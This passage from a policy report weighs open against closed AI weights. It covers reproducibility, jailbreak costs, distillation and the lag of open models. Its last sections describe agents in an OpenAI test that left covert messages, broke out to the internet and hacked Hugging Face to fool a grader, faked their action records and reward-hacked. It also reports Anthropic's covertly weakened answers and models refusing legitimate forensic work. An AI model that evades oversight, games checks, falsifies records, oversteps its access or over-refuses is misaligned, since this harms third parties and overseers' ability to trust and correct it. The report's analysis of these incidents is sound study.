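| Testing hardware | 1% |

For comparison, Miller and colleagues looked at 137 papers that used closed models. In nearly all of them, the researchers had only sent requests to the models and studied the answers. The exceptions included eight papers on fine-tuning GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which Miller and colleagues had searched for separately because their main sample of closed-model papers contained none.

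The survey by Miller and colleagues shows that researchers use weights for many things that commercial services don't offer. For example, a team at Ohio State University fine-tuned open models on chemistry data, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. The survey doesn't show how much of all research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues chose the most cited papers and deliberately left out those whose researchers only sent requests to open models.

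But the researchers did this work while the most capable models were closed. Most of the models in the survey had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for a university to run. The survey is therefore strong evidence that science would lose a lot if nobody published weights, and weaker evidence that it loses much when one developer keeps its best model closed.

### Results that nobody can repeat

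Many researchers choose closed models even when open ones are available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in the abstracts of biomedical papers published between 2022 and March 2026. Of these mentions, 77.7% were of commercial closed models and 12.2% were of open-weight ones. The rest were of products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no public record of versions.

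In about 42% of mentions, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after that. Nobody can rerun those studies exactly, although this doesn't mean their results were wrong. Wolfrath and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the abstracts, so their count may also become impossible to repeat.

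Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat experiments from software engineering papers at two 2024 conferences. Of the 85 papers they started with, 18 used OpenAI models and came with code and data that looked complete. The team got only five of the 18 to run. They partly reproduced the results of two and could not reproduce those of the other three.

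One of the five had reported that GPT-4 successfully translated Python code into other languages 79.9% of the time. In 15 new runs, the highest rate was 56%. The paper hadn't stated which version of GPT-4 it used, so a change in the model is only one possible explanation. Most of another study was impossible to repeat because OpenAI had withdrawn the model.

Missing files and unrecorded software versions each affected six of the 18 studies, and publishing the weights would not have fixed either problem. Closed weights were a smaller obstacle, since retired models affected at least four studies.

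A model can also change while keeping its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study that tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers. Some scores changed by as much as 60% between versions. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can investigate why its scores changed.

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and set Claude Fable 5 to give weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic apologised within about a day of the launch and said it would make the restriction visible. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, called the company "anti-science". A researcher who had tested Fable 5 on this kind of work would have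 mistaken the weakened answers for the model's real ability.

A downloaded model never changes, but it remains available only if someone keeps a copy. Sarkar (2026) ran the study *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* on eight open-weight models through a commercial hosting service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Sarkar can no longer run the study as designed, even though the models' weights were public. Wolfrath and colleagues suggest storing a copy of the weights alongside the paper when a result has to last.

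Even the same model can give different outputs. Sarkar repeatedly asked each model to list the rules and other parts of a prompt. The models identified exactly the same parts every time in only 28% of cases. Researchers who want a result that others can check therefore also need to record their settings, software and hardware, and to run the experiment more than once.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

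The best-documented case of closed models failing a defender comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI models broke into its systems in July 2026, its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the intruders had done, which passwords and keys they had touched, and which actions were decoys.

They first tried leading closed models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the work required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused "a large part of that work".

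Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no data, including the stolen credentials, left the company. Hugging Face did not yet know that the attack had come from OpenAI's models. If it had used OpenAI's service for the analysis, it would have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company responsible for those models.

The safeguards failed because they screened requests by their content, and a victim's request contains the same code as an attacker's. Better filters might make fewer mistakes, but a criminal can also claim to be investigating an attack. The safeguards did not obstruct the intruder in this way because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for a test.

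People drew different conclusions. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that a company under attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get its account flagged. But Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

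Sacks has a point about tasks that GLM-5.2 can already do. Attackers can download it too, and in the American government's tests it refused none of the attack tasks that lacked an openly malicious purpose. Blocking the same help on a closed model therefore hinders defenders and gives little protection. His argument is much weaker for tasks that only a model like Astra can do, because attackers have no open model that can do them.

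This is also a single case, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Its engineers could set up GLM-5.2 during an emergency, which many companies could not. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a smaller victim would need a server with eight top-end chips, and another replied that four much smaller machines would be enough, though a hospital with no AI specialists would struggle with either setup.

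Another answer is a trusted-access scheme, in which the developer checks who a defender is and then relaxes some of the safeguards for that account. On 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. Such a scheme helps only if defenders join before they are attacked, and they must still send sensitive data to the developer. The developer, and possibly its government, also decides who gets help, as ENISA found when it lost access to Mythos. Trusted access may still be the only practical option for a company that can't run its own model.

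### Sharing more without publishing weights

Developers could give researchers much of what they need while keeping the weights closed. Keeping old versions available and letting users choose an exact one would solve a good part of the replication problem. Michaelov and colleagues know of no developer that firmly commits to doing this. OpenAI says its dated versions stay stable, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how well this promise holds.

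A researcher access programme could also let outside researchers study a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already lets researchers read the internal activity of widely used open-weight models over the internet, and a developer could build something similar for a closed model. But Miller and colleagues note that deeper access could expose valuable trade secrets, so companies have good reason to limit it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access to models' internals as very limited, and says that access in general is at the developer's discretion. A developer that chooses who may study its model can exclude its critics, and researchers who hope to be invited back may soften their criticism.

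Secure facilities suit models that are too dangerous to publish. Outside testers work on the developer's premises or on locked-down machines, and can see a great deal without taking the weights away. One of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it and restricted research access, so outsiders need its permission to study the model's behaviour. OpenAI let in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their staff worked on site and took no payment, according to breached.company (2026).

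This kind of access matters after an accident, because the victim has only its own records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that an outside regulator usually starts with only a model's inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to learn more. But few people can use a secure facility, so other researchers can't rerun the tests and have to trust the visitors and the developer. It helps if the visitors publish the terms of their access, as OpenAI said METR and Redwood would.

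Testers also need legal protection. Researchers have to try to break a safeguard to find out whether it works, which can look exactly like misuse and may violate the developer's terms. A promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith would be a small burden on a developer. It would need clear rules, such as reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it, so that criminals could not easily claim its protection. The promise would make existing access safer for researchers to use, but it would not let them see inside the model if they couldn't already.

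Researchers can often work around closed weights by using a somewhat weaker open model. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face, and the distilled versions of R1 were good enough to find patterns behind a model's reasoning. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, so closed weights delay many findings rather than prevent them.

A weaker model is a poor substitute for a stronger one when the behaviour depends on ability. For example, studying Kimi K3 would not necessarily have revealed that Astra would form hypotheses and build its own tools during an attack. Models from the same family can differ too. In Sarkar's experiment, a score of 1 meant that a model identified the same parts of a prompt every time. On the 18 prompts that both completed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.77 and the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.39. Mistral's larger model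 scored slightly higher than its smaller one, so there was no simple rule for predicting a large model's behaviour from a small one.

Research therefore suffers most when the most capable models are closed, but these are often the most dangerous to publish. For a model like Astra, giving researchers access in secure facilities is better than publishing the weights, even though it helps far fewer people. For an older or less capable model, publishing may add little risk and would allow much more research. A developer could, for instance, consider publishing a model's weights when it retires the model, so that others can still check the studies that used it.

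On these grounds alone, a closed model would satisfy the second claim only if it caused intolerable harm that researchers or defenders would have prevented with the weights. Hugging Face lost some time, and many scientists can't repeat their work, but neither is harm on that scale. The more serious possibility is that a widely used closed model has a dangerous flaw that outsiders would have found by looking inside it. Nobody can rule this out, because the people who might find such a flaw don't have access.

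### What weights leave out

Public weights let researchers examine a model, but not how it was trained. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that some of R1's reasoning was hard to explain because DeepSeek had not disclosed exactly what data it used. None of the open models in CSET's survey had public data from their main stage of training either. Without that data, researchers can't easily tell whether a model worked out the answer to a test question or was trained on it.

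The filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance* also needed more than weights. O'Brien and colleagues could attribute the difference in knowledge to filtering only because they had trained models with and without it themselves. Casper and colleagues add that developers often don't report how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds in one model and fails in another.

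A few developers publish much more. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families released with their training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to see when an ability appears, and search the data for what might have caused it.

Developers of closed models can still publish test results and methods, which can be as useful as publishing weights. Outsiders learned about the hidden limits on Fable 5 from a paragraph in Anthropic's 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests and safeguards. Leading Chinese developers publish many of the best open weights but have released safety results for very few of their models.

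Complete openness can conflict with safety, however. A developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training data should not publish the removed documents, because an attacker could train the model on them to restore the missing knowledge. The developer can still publish how the filter works, how much data it removed and how the model performed after deliberate tampering.

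## How the capabilities of closed models reach others

Keeping a model's weights closed limits who can run it, but its abilities can still reach other people: customers can misuse the developer's service, thieves can copy the weights, competitors can train their own models on its answers, and other companies can independently build equally capable models. Misuse and copying were common in 2026, and most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Closed deployment therefore delays the spread of a dangerous ability more than it prevents it, and the value of the delay depends on how defenders use the time.

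### Misuse through the service

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public test of how easily people can misuse AI models. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI invited the public to attack agents based on 22 models, with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people tried to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, for example by getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. More than 60,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 30, and every model broke its rules at least once on every task.

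The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most of the models broke their rules on nearly every task within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

The competition is only rough evidence about customers who misuse closed models. Some of the 22 models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, had open weights, and many of the tasks concerned ordinary company rules. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that the user typed. The lower figure is more relevant here, because a customer who wants help with a crime can ask for it directly, while a hidden attack usually harms the customer.

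FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested severe misuse more directly in July 2026. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it sent four closed models several hundred thousand prompts asking for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among others. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as jailbreaks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It then estimated how much an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find one.

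| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all subjects; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 |

An attacker whose request Fable 5 refuses can try Grok, so the strongest safeguards protect the public only against abilities that models with weaker safeguards lack. The estimates also assume an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. Davies reported a 100% success rate against frontier models in *State of Jailbreaks*, although better safeguards had made the work much harder. A government or a large criminal group could easily afford $14,000.

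### What Anthropic found and banned

When an attacker jailbreaks a closed model, the developer can still see the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including the five cases of potentially dangerous biological research mentioned earlier.

One case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive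 models.

The filters worked better against the researcher planning bird flu experiments. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with models from Anthropic's weakest class, because the stronger ones blocked the topic. Anthropic judged that the models had given mainly clerical help.

In another case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filter did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two researchers who worked on toxins also met little resistance. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to judge experts' work on new compounds.

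Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that a filter can't separate good uses from bad ones in advanced biology, and that it can offer such abilities safely only to users whose identity and institution it has verified.

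Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but most of those bans may have had nothing to do with dangerous misuse, because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking any of its rules, including those on where people may use Claude.

A ban can also come too late to stop the use of what a customer has built. One customer used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The system runs on other models on local computers, so banning the customer did not stop it. A group in Yemen used Claude to write missile guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic banned the group, but it had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

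### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gains nearly everything that a public release would give them. A government that steals a model will probably keep it secret, though, so the theft may spread the model's capabilities to only one more organisation. A thief who shares the copy can make the model public permanently, as happened when Meta's first LLaMA leaked.

The likelihood of theft depends on who is trying to steal the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five security levels, from one that stops amateurs to one that could stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. A developer that keeps a dangerous model closed should therefore explain which kinds of attacker its security can stop. Security that stops criminals may be enough for a model that would mainly help criminals, but not for one that a hostile state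 would spend years trying to steal.

Attackers already steal other large and valuable digital property. Anthropic describes criminals who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. By comparison, Kimi K3's weights would fill about 2.8 terabytes. In another attack, the same criminal network went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian-speaking espionage group stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built.

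These victims may have had much weaker security than a leading AI company, so the cases don't show how often an attack on OpenAI or Anthropic would succeed. But attackers' tools are improving. GPT-6.2 Astra's success inside a hardened test network suggests that a developer needs better security now than it did a year ago to stop the same attackers.

### Distillation

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and companies often use it legitimately on their own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version. Anthropic calls it illicit when another company does it secretly and on an industrial scale, usually through fake accounts.

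Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese companies, and it gives the volume for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
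| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The other two companies were SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which appears to have set up its own reseller to collect such records. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi.

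Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with all seven companies. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the companies' models improved. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material to train three generations of Qwen, but nobody has measured how good those models would have been without it.

Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's outputs, could undermine a decision to keep weights closed. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. The distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can download abilities that came partly from a closed model.

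A developer can make distillation harder. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, its researchers tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5. They gave up because of Fable's safeguards and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. Restricting access to selected partners therefore gives some protection that a service open to the public can't.

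The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in hacking. This hypothesis is plausible, since a model can't learn much about writing exploits from another model's refusals.

### How far behind open models are

A company can also reach the same ability through its own research, and other closed developers may do so very quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. One company's caution won't keep an ability scarce for long if its competitors sell it, although those competitors can still monitor and ban their customers.

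Open-weight models take longer to catch up. The Singapore Consensus puts their lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Broad measures tend to give the shortest estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined the results of many tests and found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Using a different index, yaroslavvb found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

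Estimated lags are mostly longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short technical tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks, but it considers the second figure weaker evidence because it used fewer of those tests.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI tested it in April 2026 on a set that included unpublished tests, and found it about eight months behind. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. Private tests are therefore a better guide to how an open model would perform on tasks its developer had not prepared it for.

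The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up unless the closed model is clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model to score higher, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

The comparison also leaves out some closed models, because leading companies don't always release their best ones. Open models may therefore trail the most capable model in existence by more than any of these estimates. But AISI may have slightly overestimated their lag, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

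It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. AISI's estimate for hacking has fallen from the 6-to-10-month lag it measured for most of 2025. Epoch AI's general estimate has risen slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

All these estimates measure how old a closed model was when an open one caught up with it, so they don't show how long today's best closed models will stay ahead. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

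### Falling costs and scarcer chips

Once an ability is available, more people can afford it every month. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering 75% of the questions correctly on one test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

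If the cost of hacking fell 13-fold a year, the attack on AISI's Zero Energy network that cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $13 a year later. Nobody has shown that hacking follows this trend, but attacks with open models are already cheap. AISI estimates that a full attempt on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open models. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could try it about 70 times for the cost of one attempt with Opus.

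A shortage of chips might slow the spread of new abilities. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

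Longer gaps between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. If every Moonshot release matched the closed models of four months earlier, releasing a model every six months would leave its best model between 4 and 10 months behind, or 7 on average. Releasing one every 12 months would raise the average lag to 10 months, with a range of 4 to 16.

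Other developers' releases would fill some of these gaps. DW reports that Chinese companies came within a few months of American ones despite earlier limits on chips, so the new rule may also achieve less than its supporters hope. The rule could even encourage distillation, which takes less computing power than developing the same abilities independently.

### Whether defences arrive in time

To compare the lag with the time that defenders need, let G be the lag and D the time that defences take, both in months and both counted from the closed model's release. If the ability spreads only when an open model catches up, people are exposed for D − G months, or not at all if D is smaller than G. The figures in this illustration are invented:

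| Lag (G) | Time to prepare defences (D) | Months exposed if the weights are public from the start | Months exposed if they stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 8 | 60 | 60 | 52 |

Keeping the weights closed postpones the danger by eight months, which can prevent most of the harm if defences take five months but still leaves people exposed for 12 months if defences take 20.

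Leaks reduce the benefit. If a criminal group gets the ability after two months by jailbreaking the service or stealing the weights, and defences take five months to build, everyone is exposed to that group for three months. Defenders also lose time when they get access late. Europe waited about three months for Mythos, and a defender who starts three months late and needs five months will finish in month eight, just as the open model arrives.

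Closed deployment is probably most useful against hacking, because a company can often fix a known software flaw quickly. But publishing a fix can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

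Defences that depend on recognising known malware may also protect people for less time than they used to. The Russian-speaking group that stole the drone software used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild it when they had.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm, for example by installing updates faster, keeping good backups and checking orders for synthetic DNA. They expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

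In the illustration, resilience reduces D, the defence time. Cutting D from 20 months to 12 prevents as much exposure as doubling the lag from 8 months to 16, since either change leaves four months of exposure. Resilience also works however the attacker got the ability, whether from a jailbroken service, a stolen copy or a download. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware without knowing which model wrote it.

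Biology is the hardest case for this argument, because some defences take far longer than any estimate of the lag. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating much of the world took far longer. Chikungunya still has no licensed treatment, and people have almost no immunity to the bird flu viruses in Anthropic's cases.

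Nobody can start making a vaccine for an entirely new pathogen until someone has identified it, so advance warning about an AI model doesn't help with that step. Governments could start at once on general defences, such as vaccine factories and better ventilation, but these may take years. If they take five years, an eight-month lag leaves people exposed for 52 of the 60 months.

An eight-month delay may still matter a great deal when one successful attack could kill millions of people. Defences take a long time to build, which is also a good reason to keep the most dangerous biological abilities out of open models for as long as possible. But an open model will probably catch up with closed models long before those defences are ready, so governments would need to start building defences before a dangerous model exists. Developers would also need to control access to biological abilities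 in closed models.

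## Harm from models before or without release

Jailbreaks, theft and distillation give people access to a model's abilities. A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, and then it matters much less who holds the weights. An AI agent is a model that works through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's internal systems. The model proposes an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. If the model is misaligned, meaning that it takes actions its developers and users did not intend, the software will usually carry those out too. The damage depends on how capable the model is and what its tools can reach.

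Employees of the company that trained a new model are nearly always the first to run it with tools. A misaligned model can therefore cause harm well before its release, or even if it is never released. In July 2026 a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release led an attack on another company's servers.

### Use inside the company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that AI companies will use the most advanced models internally before anyone else can use them, and that hardly any rules covered such use. They worried most about two outcomes. In one, a few people use an internal model to gain power unnoticed, much as in the coup scenarios described earlier. In the other, a company uses a misaligned model for its own AI research and loses control of the model.

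A model that does AI research is well placed to cause lasting damage, because its flaws could carry over into later models. It may write the code that trains the next model, produce some of the training data and help test the result. The people in charge might then see only test reports that the flawed model had helped to write.

Checks before internal use catch only some problems. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let agents based on Mythos Preview work widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use. A day is too short to learn much about agents that run for a long time on a network.

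### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, as it does before a release to decide what safeguards a model needs. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block such work so that the scores wouldn't understate what the models can do.

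Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other was an internal research model of about the same size that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the METR and Redwood researchers whom OpenAI allowed to investigate after the incident, estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

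On 8 July OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. But the agents got software packages from a shared internal store, and some found that they could leave messages there for others. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, assigning one another work and sharing what they had learned. Agents also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet.

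There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Around 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server instances, took full control of at least one machine, collected internal passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one instance to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

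According to OpenAI, the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat, thinking it might store solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they wrongly believed that the grader would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained the text in an unintended way.

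The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Some also learned to fake parts of their own records, so that a record showed one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in about 7% of the records they examined. These were small experiments meant to deceive the grader, not people, but the same technique could mislead anyone who relies on the records.

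Wijk and colleagues point out a weakness in their own account. The records were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. They caught it making errors and can't rule out that it misled them.

### The delay

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and late that month an internal team saw one of them using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Later signs were clearer:

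| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | The package store had failed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
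| 19 July | Accounts linked to the package store were behaving oddly | Investigated and began stopping the test |
| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | Told Hugging Face that the two incidents were probably connected |

OpenAI learned of its part in the attack nine days after its agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers. By then Hugging Face had analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2 and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI.

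The June and July alerts reached people who understood that agents were misbehaving, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see the significance of the message board at the time. Staff treated the July failure as a security fault. They closed the holes they had found and restarted the tests, and the agents found a new way out within about a day.

### Why the agents did it

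OpenAI attributes this partly to the test itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that can't solve a task honestly, but has enough compute to keep going for days, has plenty of time to try other approaches.

OpenAI's training had also rewarded similar behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a reward in an unintended way. In one training exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to make a social media post show a particular time, but gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed its clock. The training system counted this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings in this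 way more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model.

The cooperation probably came from training as well. OpenAI teaches its models to divide up work through an official messaging tool. In rare cases the models had learned to improvise their own channel when that tool was missing, and training had reinforced this.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once, but none of them is very unusual by itself. Faulty tasks are hard to keep out of a huge training run, and customers want agents that keep trying and work well together. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

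### Less public and less protected

OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the attack, and its filters would have marked the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the standard software and instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of the level in the research setting. Codex also has an optional second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked.

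OpenAI ran these tests of its own safeguards after it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them. A large difference is still plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol provides the best comparison because it was on sale with filters and monitoring while copies without them took part in the attack.

Risk therefore did depend on the deployment type, but the less public setting had less protection. A scale from closed to open shows who can access a model, and is easily misread as a scale from safe to dangerous. L(closed) depends on the least harmful closed deployment type, which for a model like Sol may be general access through a service. But a company has to run the model internally before it can offer that access, and the filters it later adds for customers don't prevent harm during that internal use.

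OpenAI has since cut back internet access for its research systems and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore already knew how to build most of the protection that internal use lacked.

### Mythos 5 and the open-source project

Later in July, AISI had a similar problem in its own tests, which put seven models through a total of 122 runs on simulated company networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations on the live internet, in ten of those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had given the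 agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not need to break out of anything.

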